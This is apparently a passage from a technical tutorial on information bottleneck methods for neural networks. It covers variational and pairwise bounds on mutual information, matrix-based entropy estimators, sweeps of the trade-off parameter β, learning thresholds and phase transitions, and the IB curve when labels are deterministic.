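The vertical coordinate is I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T). Calculating H(Y|T) exactly requires the true forecast p(y|t), which depends on every input that could have produced t. The decoder supplies a substitute forecast, q(y|t). Its average log loss, or cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

E[−log₂ q(y|t)] = H(Y|T) + E D[p(y|t)‖q(y|t)].

The divergence can't be negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|T). Subtracting it from H(Y) gives

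I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

The bound is exact when the decoder's predicted distributions equal the true ones. Training can't change H(Y), so raising the bound is the same as lowering the usual classification loss. For a numerical target, lowering the mean squared error raises the bound, because that error is the log loss of a Gaussian prediction with fixed variance. Computing the bound takes one decoder pass per example.

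In the weather station example, the message that names the pair carries 0.531 bits about rain. A decoder that forecasts 80% where 90% is correct has a cross-entropy of 0.522 bits, so the bound is 0.478 bits. If it forecasts 99.99%, the bound falls to −0.33 bits, although the message is unchanged. A low bound can therefore come from a badly calibrated decoder as well as a poor representation.

### VIB and its reference distribution

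The difficulty with the horizontal coordinate is the overall distribution p(t), which mixes the encoder's outputs for all possible inputs. By definition,

I(X;T) = E D[p(t|x)‖p(t)].

Alemi and colleagues replace p(t) with a reference distribution r(t) that is easy to write down. The substitution changes the average divergence by a known amount:

I(X;T) = E D[p(t|x)‖r(t)] − D[p(t)‖r(t)] ≤ E D[p(t|x)‖r(t)].

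This is an upper bound. It exceeds the true value by the divergence between the actual distribution of T, p(t), and the reference, r(t), so it is exact only when r(t) = p(t).

In their MNIST network, the encoder has two layers of 1,024 units and outputs a mean mₖ and a standard deviation sₖ for each of 256 bottleneck units. The reference is a standard Gaussian in every dimension. The divergence for one image is then

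½ Σₖ (mₖ² + sₖ² − 1 − ln sₖ²) nats.

The formula involves only one image at a time, so the computation per batch grows linearly with the number of images. Other versions of the method use different references, such as the product of Student's t-distributions that Kolchinsky and colleagues describe. Training its parameters with the network tightens the bound.

A fixed Gaussian reference gives a loose bound when T forms clusters, as it should in a good classifier. Suppose T is one number, and the encoder sends half the inputs to −a and half to +a before adding noise of standard deviation σ. If the two clusters hardly overlap, T carries 1 bit about X. Even with the best scale for the Gaussian, the VIB bound is ½ log₂(1 + a²/σ²), which keeps growing as the clusters tighten. VIB therefore penalizes the network for precision that carries no further information about X.

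### Nonlinear IB and pairwise distances

Nonlinear IB uses the training points instead of a reference distribution. Let the input be one of N training points, and let the encoder turn point i into a Gaussian pᵢ centred on f(xᵢ). The distribution of T is then a mixture of N equally weighted Gaussians. Unlike a single Gaussian, a mixture generally has no closed-form entropy.

Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, bound it with an inequality for the average logarithm of a sum:

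E[ln Σⱼ Zⱼ] ≥ ln Σⱼ exp(E[ln Zⱼ]).

They set Zⱼ = pⱼ(t)/N and average over t drawn from pᵢ. The average of ln pⱼ(t) equals −H(pᵢ) − D[pᵢ‖pⱼ]. Putting this into the mixture entropy and subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves

I(X;T) ≤ −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−D[pᵢ‖pⱼ])].

If every point has the same noise variance σ² in each direction, the divergence is a scaled squared distance:

D[pᵢ‖pⱼ] = ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² / 2σ².

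The expression in square brackets is roughly the fraction of the data that can't be distinguished from point i using T. If T groups the data into ten tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, this fraction is one tenth for every point, and the bound is log₂ 10 bits.

Replacing the KL divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is a quarter as large for Gaussians with equal covariance, turns the formula into a lower bound. Kolchinsky and Tracey prove that the two bounds meet when every pair of points is either very close together or very far apart. The bounds are looser at intermediate distances. The table compares all the bounds, in bits, for the two-cluster example.

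| a/σ | True I(X;T) | Pairwise lower bound | Pairwise upper bound | VIB upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.316 | 0.817 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.913 | 0.817 | 1.000 | 1.161 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.044 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.011 |

The pairwise bound is much better for distinct clusters, but the VIB bound is better when the clusters overlap heavily, because their mixture is then almost a single Gaussian. Kolchinsky and colleagues expect their estimate to be more accurate, and near the corner point they are very likely right. At strong compression, which estimate is more accurate depends on the shape of the representation.

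The type of noise also affects the pairwise upper bound. With uniform noise, two components of equal size and different centres each cover some region that the other doesn't, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. The bound then has the same value as if every point were perfectly distinguishable, however much the components overlap.

The sum runs over all pairs, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 256 requires 65,536 distances between points with five coordinates each, or about 330,000 multiplications. Passing the same batch of MNIST images through the published encoder takes about 30 million multiplications, so the sum adds little computation at this batch size. Using the whole training set would require 3.6 billion distances per step.

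Small batches also limit the pairwise formula, whose value cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of points. That is 8 bits for a batch of 256, whereas a representation of the MNIST training set can hold 15.9 bits. The formula gives an upper bound on I(X;T) only for the points in the sum, so its value for one batch can be below the I(X;T) of the full training set. The VIB term has no such limit, and its batch average is an unbiased estimate of the bound for the whole set.

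### One training step

Both methods subtract β times an upper bound on I(X;T) from a lower bound on I(T;Y). The result is a lower bound on the IB Lagrangian, so with exact averages neither method can overstate how well an encoder does. In practice they minimise the same quantity with its sign reversed and the constant H(Y) left out. One step looks like this, with f for the encoder and q for the decoder:

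```
take a batch of 256 training pairs (x_i, y_i)
m_i = f(x_i)                       # encoder output
e_i = fresh draw from N(0, I)      # random noise
t_i = m_i + sigma * e_i            # noisy bottleneck
L   = -mean_i  ln q(y_i | t_i)     # cross-entropy

nonlinear IB:
  C = -mean_i  ln( mean_j  exp( -|m_i - m_j|^2 / (2 sigma^2) ) )
VIB with the same noise for every input:
  C = mean_i  1/2 sum_k ( m_ik^2 + sigma^2 - 1 - ln sigma^2 )

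J = L + beta * C
move f, sigma and q a small step down the gradient of J
```

The distribution of the noise e doesn't depend on the weights. Once e is drawn, t is a differentiable function of m and σ, so the gradient can pass through t to the encoder. This is the reparameterisation trick, and a single draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The compression term uses the noiseless outputs m because the formulas already average over the noise.

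The pairwise compression term depends only on distances between points relative to σ, so it draws nearby points together without constraining where the cluster sits. The VIB term pulls every point towards zero and every noise variance towards one, regardless of the other points.

At each training step, the 2017 version of nonlinear IB drew a second, larger batch for the compression term, because the pairwise estimate needs more points when T has many dimensions, while small batches suit the cross-entropy. It also represented the inputs with a smooth mixture, and an optimiser reset the mixture's width at every step. The 2019 version dropped the mixture because it added complexity and wasn't necessary for good performance.

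### The published nonlinear IB network

Kolchinsky and colleagues used the same small design for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and California house prices.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Encoder | two layers of 128 ReLU units, then five linear units |
| Noise | Gaussian, one trainable variance σ² for all inputs and units, starting at 1 |
| Decoder | one layer of 128 ReLU units, then a linear output layer |
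| Prediction loss | cross-entropy for classes, mean squared error for prices |
| Optimiser | Adam with the standard TensorFlow settings |
| Batch size | 256 |
| Data split | 80% for training, 20% for validation |
| Stopping rule | stop after 50 epochs without a better validation objective |

For MNIST, the network has about 120,000 trainable parameters. The five bottleneck units are linear so that the clusters can spread as far apart as they need to. The published runs penalise C² instead of C, which gives more stable results across the whole curve when the input determines the label. Nonlinear IB predicted slightly better at equal compression on all three datasets than VIB trained with the same architecture and noise model.

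Early stopping uses the full objective, including the compression term, so training can continue after validation accuracy levels off, as long as the network is still discarding information. Stopping based on accuracy alone might leave the network too far to the right on the information plane.

### Two ways to get the noise scale wrong

If σ starts too small, the points begin many standard deviations apart, so every term exp(−D) between different points is almost zero and C is approximately the logarithm of the batch size. For two points d standard deviations apart, the pull between them is roughly proportional to d·exp(−d²/2), which is 0.6 at one standard deviation, 0.00002 at five and about 2 × 10⁻²¹ at ten. The gradient with respect to σ vanishes in the same way, so the optimiser can't fix this by raising the noise. The network then trains as if β were zero, much like the deterministic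 layer with its constant I(X;T).

If σ is too large, the noise hides the differences between images. The decoder then receives almost the same input for every image, so the cross-entropy provides little useful signal for training the encoder. The easiest way to lower the objective is to shrink all the encoder's outputs towards one point. The network collapses to a constant, and both coordinates fall to about zero.

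The value of C in the first few epochs helps distinguish these failures. With batches of 256, a C that stays at 5.55 nats (8 bits) suggests too little noise. A C near zero with a cross-entropy of 2.30 nats, the value for guessing among ten equally likely digits, means collapse. But a constant encoder is also the correct solution when β is above the problem's threshold, so collapse is evidence of a noise problem only if β is well below that threshold.

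Kolchinsky and colleagues found that training works with starting values of σ² across several orders of magnitude. Strictly, σ needn't be trainable at all in their network, because the linear layer can rescale the distances instead. VIB with trainable noise is less prone to the first failure, since its term −ln σ² has a steep gradient when σ is small. Alemi and colleagues did observe the noise shrinking towards zero during training when β approached zero, but the loss then has nothing that favours keeping the noise.

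### A matrix-based measure without noise

Yu, Yu and Príncipe (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, keep the network deterministic and change the measure of information. For a batch of n points, they fill an n × n matrix with similarities, exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖²/2w²), where w is a chosen width. Dividing the matrix by the sum of its diagonal makes its eigenvalues λ add up to one, like probabilities. They then define an entropy of order α:

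H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ λᵢ^α.

If all n points coincide, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If they are all far apart, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the entropy is log₂ n. Ten tight clusters of equal size give ten eigenvalues of one tenth, and so log₂ 10 bits. A second matrix does the same for the inputs. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and normalising again gives a joint entropy, and the compression term is

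I_α(X;T) = H_α(X) + H_α(T) − H_α(X,T).

Yu and colleagues show that this expression has an exact gradient, so it can be used directly in the loss. The prediction term is the usual cross-entropy.

The width w serves the same purpose as noise in the other methods, since points much closer together than w count as the same. They set w from the average distance between each point and its ten nearest neighbours, so shrinking the whole representation uniformly doesn't count as compression. It also means that I_α isn't a bound on I(X;T), which is still infinite or constant for such a network. Plots of I_α and plots from VIB therefore show different quantities under the same axis label. Finding the eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³.

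With this method Yu and colleagues reached a test error of 1.13% on MNIST, against 1.17% when they ran VIB, a difference of four images in 10,000. They used β = 10⁻⁶ and batches of 100, which limit I_α to 6.6 bits, so the penalty never exceeded seven millionths of a bit. The result is therefore weak evidence that compression lowered the error. On CIFAR-10, with β = 0.01, the error was 5.66% with their method, 7.36% for the same network without it and 9.31% with VIB.

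Recent work has extended the measure. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) uses it to train a network one layer at a time. *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Double Information Bottleneck* (2025) keeps only part of the eigenvalue spectrum to make the measure more robust to noisy data. *Modeling Higher-Order Brain Interactions via a Multi-View Information Bottleneck Framework* (2026) calculates a separate entropy for each of three views of brain-scan data in every batch and penalises all three entropies.

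### The mapping approach

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach*, avoid bounding the two information terms separately. They start from the self-consistent equation for the optimal encoder. With natural logarithms, and with the forecast inside a logarithm instead of a divergence, it is

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp[(1/β) Σ p(y|x) ln r(y|t)] / A(x),

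where r(y|t) is the decoder's forecast and A(x) is the normalising factor. Substituting this encoder back into the objective cancels most of it. What remains to minimise is the average of −ln A(x), which depends only on p(t) and r.

The next step removes p(t). Any continuous distribution for T is a transformation of a fixed one, such as a standard Gaussian Z. The network can absorb the transformation into its forecast, so it only has to learn r(y|z). For n inputs and m random draws of z, the loss is

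−(1/n) Σᵢ ln [(1/m) Σⱼ exp((1/β) · ℓᵢⱼ)],

where ℓᵢⱼ is the average of ln r(y|zⱼ) over labels drawn for input i. Each step draws inputs, labels and values of z, evaluates the loss over all n × m pairs and updates r. Chen and colleagues prove that the lowest value of the loss converges to the true optimum as the samples grow, given a suitable network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find that value.

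The method has no encoder network, and an input affects the loss only through its labels. On MNIST, where each image has one label, two images of the same digit therefore contribute identical terms, whatever their pixels. Chen and colleagues obtained points there that lie almost exactly on the theoretical curve. This shows that the method can solve the problem for ten labels, but it doesn't test whether a network can extract those labels from images. The encoder formula also needs p(y|x), so it can't produce T for a new image whose label is unknown. The method is better suited to estimating the limit than to training a classifier that should approach it.

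### Newer bounds and estimators

Variational training is still the usual starting point. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) describes neural IB in general as minimising cross-entropy plus a weighted divergence from a reference distribution, which is the VIB loss.

To address the problem with clusters, *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) trains a separate reference r(t|y) for each class. The average divergence from this reference is an upper bound on I(X;T|Y), the information about the input that T retains beyond the label. The bound is exact when r(t|y) = p(t|y). If each class forms one Gaussian cluster, a Gaussian reference can match it exactly, and the loss no longer penalizes the network for keeping the classes apart. Since I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y), a penalty weight of γ on I(X;T|Y)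 corresponds to β = γ/(1 + γ) in the ordinary Lagrangian.

Other work aims to estimate mutual information more accurately in general. *FMMI* (2025) trains a network to move samples gradually from a distribution in which the two variables are independent to their actual joint distribution, then calculates the mutual information from how much this flow spreads or contracts. Diffusion-based estimators such as MINDE and InfoBridge also compare these two distributions, using learned random processes. According to *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026), these estimators avoid the ceiling that limits variational estimators when the true mutual information is high.

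These estimators can err in either direction, whereas the VIB and cross-entropy bounds err in a known one. The estimators also require training a separate network. During IB training, that network would have to be updated as the encoder changes at every step, so the estimators are better suited to use after training, when the encoder is fixed. Even then, the estimate depends on when the estimator's own training stops. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) proposes an early-stopping rule and a check that repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data to reveal bias.

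## Sweeping the trade-off parameter

Training a network at one value of β, the weight on I(X;T), gives one point on the information plane. To draw a curve, researchers train a series of networks at different values of β. Poorly chosen values leave long gaps in the curve, and a run that converges to a bad solution gives a point well below it.

### A procedure for the sweep

1. Choose the top of the range. No encoder beats a constant when β is 1 or more, so 1 is always high enough.
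2. Choose the bottom by dividing β by ten until prediction on the training data matches that of a network trained with β = 0.
3. Space the first values evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and so on down to 0.001.
4. Train three to five networks at each value, from different random seeds.
5. At each β, keep the network with the highest I(T;Y) − βI(X;T), using the same data and the same estimators for all of them.
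6. Where two neighbouring points lie far apart on the plane, add the geometric mean of their two values of β and go back to step 4.

The logarithmic scale is only a starting point, because nobody knows in advance where the curve bends. Kolchinsky and colleagues chose their ranges empirically, so that the trained models covered the whole curve. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, Ono and colleagues, 2024) used 15 values, one per power of ten from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and then steps of 0.1 from 0.1 to 1. For a dataset of heart recordings, it added eight more between 0.02 and 0.09.

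The noisy bit from the exact calculations shows why step 6 matters. Of the ten parameter values from 1 down to 0.001, the eight lowest give points within 0.002 bits of the right-hand end of the curve. The value 0.5 gives I(X;T) = 0.70 bits, and 1 gives zero. The first refinement, at 0.71, adds no new point because it is still above the threshold of 0.64. The second, at 0.59, gives a point at 0.33 bits, near the middle of the gap between zero and 0.70.

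Several seeds are necessary at each β because the objective is non-convex and runs can reach different solutions. The run to keep is the one with the best objective, which is not always the most accurate, since a network that compresses little may well predict better. It also helps to score every network at every β in the sweep, which takes almost no computation because the score depends only on the network's two coordinates. If a network trained at β = 0.1 scores better at β = 0.2 than the network trained there, the latter has reached a suboptimal solution.

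### The learning threshold

Above some value of β, the best encoder is a constant. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019), Wu, Fischer and colleagues studied where this threshold lies and how to estimate it before a sweep. They multiply the prediction term by β, so the β values below are the reciprocals of theirs.

Consider an encoder that sends a very weak signal, T = εh(X) + noise, where h is some function of the input and ε is small. Both coordinates are then proportional to a variance. I(X;T) grows with the variance of h(X), and I(T;Y) grows with the variance of its average given the label. A weak signal therefore beats a constant if

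β < Var(E[h(X)|Y]) / Var(h(X)).

The largest value of this ratio over all functions h is the squared maximal correlation between X and Y. At any β below this value, learning something about X can give a better objective value than learning nothing. The true threshold can be higher, because a strong signal sometimes improves the objective even when a weak one does not.

For two equally frequent classes whose labels flip with probability ρ, the best h is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Its average given the observed label is ±(1 − 2ρ), so the ratio is (1 − 2ρ)², which is 0.36 with 20% label noise.

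Wu and colleagues tested a case of this kind by training VIB networks to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart after flipping 20% of the labels. Accuracy on the true labels stayed at chance for every β below 3.25 and rose sharply above it. Their β multiplies the prediction term, so 3.25 is equivalent to a weight of about 0.31 on I(X;T). The network starts to learn only at a somewhat lower weight than the formula's 0.36.

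The label noise alone doesn't explain the difference. In the same study, VIB networks trained on two well-separated Gaussian clusters followed the formula closely:

| Label noise ρ | (1 − 2ρ)² | Observed onset | Estimate using a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.922 | 0.943 | 0.926 |
| 0.10 | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.361 |
| 0.30 | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
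| 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| 0.48 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0034 |

Wu and colleagues favour limited capacity as the explanation. When they trained encoders with 128 and with 512 units per hidden layer on the two digits, the narrower ones began to learn only at a lower value of the trade-off parameter. The variance ratio indicates how large the effect has to be. If h also varies among images of the same digit, the extra variance increases only the denominator. The threshold drops from 0.36 to 0.31 if about 15% of the encoder's variance is of this kind, a plausible share for a network at the start of training.

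Optimisation may also contribute. Just below the threshold, a weak signal brings almost no gain, so a network can stay close to a constant for a long time. The digit networks also had 256 bottleneck dimensions and a fixed Gaussian reference, whereas the cluster networks had two dimensions and a trainable mixture of 500 Gaussians. The fixed reference probably isn't the cause, since it gives a nearly exact bound for weak signals, but 256 noisy dimensions make the gradients noisier. Memorising the flipped labels would have the opposite effect, because it makes the labels look certain and pushes the threshold towards 1.

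With more classes, the first thing worth learning is often one group of inputs. For a group S with total probability p(S), Wu and colleagues show that learning pays whenever

β < [p(S) / (1 − p(S))] · (Σ p(y|S)²/p(y) − 1),

with the sum over labels. The right-hand side is large when the group is big and its labels are both confident and rare elsewhere. To find such a group, their algorithm trains an ordinary classifier, sorts the inputs by the predicted probability of each class in turn, and searches for the best cut-off in each list. The last column of the table comes from this algorithm. It is accurate up to 30% noise, but at 48% it is off by a factor of two because the classifier itself is poor. When they optimised h directly on all ten MNIST digits, the group that separated first consisted mostly of ones.

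An estimate like this avoids many wasted runs when the labels are noisy. At 48% noise, every β above 0.002 gives a constant, and that range includes most of a grid that would suit clean data.

### Fresh starts, warm starts and annealing

Independent runs, each from a new random initialisation, are the simplest choice. They can run in parallel, and an error at one β doesn't spread to the next. Their weakness is that a network may start near the constant encoder, which satisfies the self-consistent equations at every β. Below the threshold, this encoder is no longer an optimum, but the network may still take a very long time to move away from it.

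For the noisy bit, each pass of the alternating algorithm near the constant solution multiplies the correlation between X and T by 0.64/β. If the correlation starts at one in a million, it takes about 15 passes to reach 0.1 at β = 0.3, 86 at β = 0.56 and 730 at β = 0.63. The objective hardly changes during most of those passes, so a typical stopping rule ends the run too early and the result is recorded as a constant solution.

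A warm start begins training from the network trained at a neighbouring β instead of from a random one. In the alternating algorithm, annealing is a chain of such warm starts. With a neural network, annealing can also change β continuously during training. Both methods take less compute per point than fresh runs because each network starts close to its solution. However, it matters whether the sweep raises or lowers β.

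When the sweep goes from strong to weak compression, β falls and the representation has to gain distinctions. A warm start from a collapsed network begins exactly at the constant solution. The discrete algorithm may be unable to add distinctions, because its update for p(t|x) contains the factor p(t), so a value of T whose probability has dropped to zero stays at zero. Adding a small random perturbation at each step helps separate values that have merged, but a value that has vanished also needs a new forecast p(y|t), and the old solution doesn't indicate which one.

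When the sweep goes from weak to strong compression, the representation only has to lose distinctions. Agmon sweeps only in this direction, and compares the difference between the two directions to the difference between discarding relevant information and learning it. A nonlinear IB sweep should start at a small positive β, however, because training with β = 0 can leave too little noise for the compression term to have a usable gradient.

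Wu and colleagues found that the starting point matters a lot on CIFAR-10 with an average of 20% label noise. Their algorithm predicted a threshold of β = 0.954, which is so high because the false labels mostly stayed within the vehicles or within the animals, leaving the distinction between the two groups almost free of noise. But networks trained from scratch learned nothing unless β was below 0.4. So they started 73 networks at β = 0.01, raised β to its target over 10,000 steps and trained for another 200,000. These networks performed above chance up to 0.954, and their accuracy was stable for the last 180,000 steps. Between 0.4 and 0.95, the same architecture at the same β gave either a constant or a working classifier, depending only on where it started.

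Annealing β upwards can also leave a run in a solution that is no longer the best one. In some problems the best encoder changes abruptly at a critical β, but the old and new encoders both satisfy the self-consistent equations on either side of it. Agmon followed both through such a point in a small problem where the input determines the label. The detailed encoder remained a solution above the critical β, where the constant encoder was better, and the constant encoder remained one below it, where the detailed encoder was better. Taking small steps in β doesn't prevent the problem, because the run's current encoder still satisfies the equations after it passes the critical value.

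The best protection against poor solutions is to sweep β both up and down, train networks from fresh seeds at a few values of β, and keep the network with the best objective value at each β. If the two sweeps and the fresh runs agree, that is fairly good evidence of a good solution. A smooth curve from a single warm-started sweep is weaker evidence, because each network starts from the previous one and carries over any flaws.

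### Later phase transitions

As β falls below the learning threshold, the representation acquires new distinctions in stages. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, call the onset of each stage a phase transition and give a condition for it. For each value t of the current representation, the maximal correlation between X and Y is computed among the inputs that produce t. A transition occurs when β falls to the square of the largest of these correlations. At that point, a new distinction improves prediction enough to offset its compression penalty, as the first one did at the learning threshold.

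For Gaussian variables, this gives the squared canonical correlations at which new directions enter. In classification, Wu and Fischer conjecture that the number of transitions is at most the number of classes minus one, because each transition separates at least one more class from the rest.

In most discrete problems, the new distinction grows from nothing. According to Agmon, either one value of T splits into two or, more commonly, a new value appears with a probability that rises from zero. The coordinates then change continuously, but their slopes against β change abruptly. Accuracy can still jump, because a very slight shift in the forecast can change which class is most probable.

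Wu and Fischer's method for predicting the transitions starts, like the threshold algorithm, by training an ordinary classifier to estimate p(y|x). It then solves the IB problem at one β with the alternating algorithm, calculates the remaining correlation from the singular values of a matrix, and sets β to the square of that correlation. After a few rounds of these steps, β settles at a transition. The method then moves β slightly further and searches for the next transition.

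Wu and Fischer tested the method on four MNIST digits, each with a different amount of label noise, and it found three transitions. The networks learned the digits in the order 2, 3, 0, 1, from least to most label noise. The first two predicted β values closely matched the onset of learning for the digits 3 and 0, but the networks learned the digit 1 at a higher β than predicted. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the method found nine transitions. Several coincided with visible jumps in accuracy, and both information-plane coordinates grew steadily in the wide interval between two transitions, from β = 0.83 to 0.62. The method seems to have missed some transitions at lower β, which Wu and Fischer suspect is due to the gap between the true objective and the variational bound that the networks optimise.

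Another approach changes the objective so that the transitions become gradual. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) replaces I(X;T) with a convex function of it, adds an entropy term and follows the solution in small steps of β. On a table of eight inputs and eight labels, this gave a smooth path where the standard method jumped. But an entropy term that was too large delayed some later splits, so the smoothed sweep is less suitable for locating the transitions.

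### Many trade-offs from one training run

A full sweep of β takes a lot of computing time. One VIB run on MNIST took Kudo and colleagues 528 seconds, so running their 15 values of β with five seeds each would take 11 hours. Their alternative, flexible VIB, trains one classifier in 439 seconds and sets β afterwards.

It relies on an approximation. Kudo and colleagues replace the log-likelihood in the VIB objective with a second-order Taylor expansion around T = 0. If the classes are equally frequent and the decoder is a single linear layer, the best encoder for every β then has an explicit formula. Each class y has a fixed target vector v_y, with one dimension fewer than there are classes. The network h learns to map each image to the vector of its class by minimising the squared error, which doesn't involve β. After training,

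T = √(1 − β) · h(X) + √β · noise,

where the noise is standard Gaussian. Turning β up from 0 to 1 fades the signal out and the noise in. The decoder's weights also follow from a formula.

The expansion limits how confident the decoder can be. The highest probability it can assign to a correct answer is 88% with two classes and 99.96% with ten. Kudo and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the decoder's outputs so that the limit becomes 99.7%. The rescaling does not change T.

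The experiments compared flexible VIB with VIB on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, street-view house numbers and the heart recordings. On the training data, the two methods' curves nearly coincided. On the test data, flexible VIB predicted better than VIB at equal compression on every dataset except the heart recordings. The table shows the best accuracy over the grid and the average calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies.

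| | No bottleneck | VIB | Flexible VIB, β = 0 | Flexible VIB, β chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MNIST | 98.52% | 98.74% | 98.73% | 98.73% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 87.94% | 87.19% | 86.53% | 86.55% |
| Accuracy, average of five | 92.14% | 92.22% | 92.35% | 92.38% |
| Calibration error, average of five | 6.04% | 1.72% | 4.43% | 1.02% |

Compression contributes almost nothing to the gain in accuracy, since flexible VIB already reaches 92.35% with β = 0. It does improve calibration, and tuning β continuously also helps, as the calibration error was 1.88% when β was restricted to the 15 grid values.

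Flexible VIB can't reveal a learning threshold. Its formula leaves some signal in T at every β below 1, but for two classes with 20% label noise, the best encoder is a constant at every β above 0.36. A sweep meant to find thresholds or transitions therefore still needs separate runs. Flexible VIB also applies only to classification. For variational autoencoders, which compress an input in order to reconstruct it, Kudo and colleagues cite MR-VAE, a 2022 method that trains a second network to adjust the first one's weights to any β.

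### Plotting each coordinate against β

The information plane does not show β, so ten networks that land on the same point look like one, and a gap in the curve looks the same whether the grid skipped those values of β or no β can reach that part of the curve. It helps to add two plots beside the plane, one of I(X;T) against β and one of I(T;Y) against β, with a shared logarithmic β axis. Showing every seed as a faint dot and the best run as a solid one makes stuck runs visible.

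The true optima obey a simple rule that we can use to check these plots. Let β rise from β₁ to β₂, and let ΔX and ΔY be the resulting drops in I(X;T) and I(T;Y). Each encoder must score at least as well at its own β as the other does, which gives

β₁ · ΔX ≤ ΔY ≤ β₂ · ΔX.

Since β₁ is smaller than β₂, neither drop can be negative, so both coordinates stay level or fall as β rises. The ratio of the two drops lies between the two values of β. For the noisy bit, raising β from 0.493 to 0.560 gives drops of 0.214 and 0.113 bits, and the ratio 0.113/0.214 is 0.53.

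A plateau is a range of β over which neither coordinate changes. It can mean that one encoder remains optimal across that range, as at a sharp corner of the IB curve. A plateau at zero at the upper end of the sweep means that β is beyond the learning threshold. But if I(X;T) plateaus at the logarithm of the batch size, the estimate has probably saturated, and if a plateau ends at a different β for each seed, the likely cause is slow optimisation.

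A kink is a point where a coordinate's slope changes abruptly without a jump in its value. It usually indicates that the representation has begun to make a new distinction. In the Gaussian example with four directions, the slope of I(X;T) against log β doubles at β = 0.5, where the second direction enters, but the curve on the information plane stays smooth there.

If a jump is genuine, the encoders on either side have the same score at the critical β, so ΔY/ΔX equals that β and the points between them lie on a straight stretch of the curve. The most common case is a jump at β = 1, caused by deterministic labels. If ΔY/ΔX clearly differs from the critical β, one of the two runs is stuck. The CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch would show such a false jump at β = 0.4, and annealing from the other side removes it.

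A non-monotone point, where a coordinate rises with β, can't be an optimum. On training data, it means that a run failed or the estimates are too noisy, and more seeds or a warm start from a better neighbour should remove it. On test data, prediction can rise with β because compression can reduce overfitting. The rule doesn't apply to accuracy either. In Wu and Fischer's CIFAR-10 sweep, training accuracy dropped for a stretch as β fell towards 0.5, and their method placed a transition on each side of that stretch. The drop alone doesn't prove that the runs failed, since I(T;Y) can increase while accuracy falls.

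## Recovering the curve when the input determines the label

In many classification problems each input has exactly one correct label, so Y = f(X) for some function f. This also holds in a training set that contains each image once, with one label per image, even if the true labels are noisy. The IB curve then has a simple formula, but sweeping β in the ordinary objective doesn't recover it, because the solution stays at the same point for almost every β and then jumps to zero. Kolchinsky and colleagues analysed this failure in their 2018 paper on deterministic scenarios and proposed a small change to the objective that avoids it.

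### Why the curve has a corner

Every encoder satisfies two bounds, I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T) and I(T;Y) ≤ H(Y). When Y = f(X), a simple encoder reaches them by computing the label f(x) and sending it with probability α, and sending a blank otherwise.

When T shows a label, no uncertainty about Y remains. A blank reveals nothing about Y, because the coin has nothing to do with the input, so the uncertainty is still H(Y). On average H(Y|T) = (1 − α)H(Y), and therefore

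I(T;Y) = αH(Y).

For the other coordinate, recall that I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y). Once we know the label, T depends only on the coin, so the last term is zero and I(X;T) is also αH(Y). As α goes from 0 to 1, the encoder moves along the diagonal from the origin to the corner point, where both coordinates equal H(Y). With a larger budget the encoder can still send the label, and no encoder can predict more than H(Y), so the curve stays flat from there on:

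F(r) = min{r, H(Y)}.

*The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) lists this among the handful of IB curves with an exact solution.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, gives a construction that moves any encoder onto the diagonal. It replaces x with a random input that has the same label, then encodes that input. This leaves I(T;Y) unchanged and lowers I(X;T) by exactly I(X;T|Y). If T was a copy of an MNIST training image, it becomes a random training image of the same digit, and I(X;T) drops from 15.9 bits to 3.3.

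The curve can follow the diagonal even when the input doesn't determine the label. According to *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026), it does so up to I(X;Y) whenever Y determines everything about X that matters for predicting Y. Suppose Y is the digit in an image together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. The image doesn't determine Y, but Y includes the digit, so the curve still rises along the diagonal to 3.3 bits, then levels off one bit below H(Y).

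### Why a sweep returns a single point

For any encoder and any β between 0 and 1, the two bounds give

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T) ≤ (1 − β)I(T;Y) ≤ (1 − β)H(Y).

The first inequality is an equality only on the diagonal, and the second only at full prediction. Both are equalities only at the corner, so the corner is the unique best point for every β strictly between 0 and 1. With ten equally frequent digits and β = 0.5, the corner scores 1.66 bits, while an encoder that reveals the label 60% of the time scores 1.00. At β = 0.1, the scores are 2.99 and 1.79. Changing β multiplies all scores on the diagonal by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

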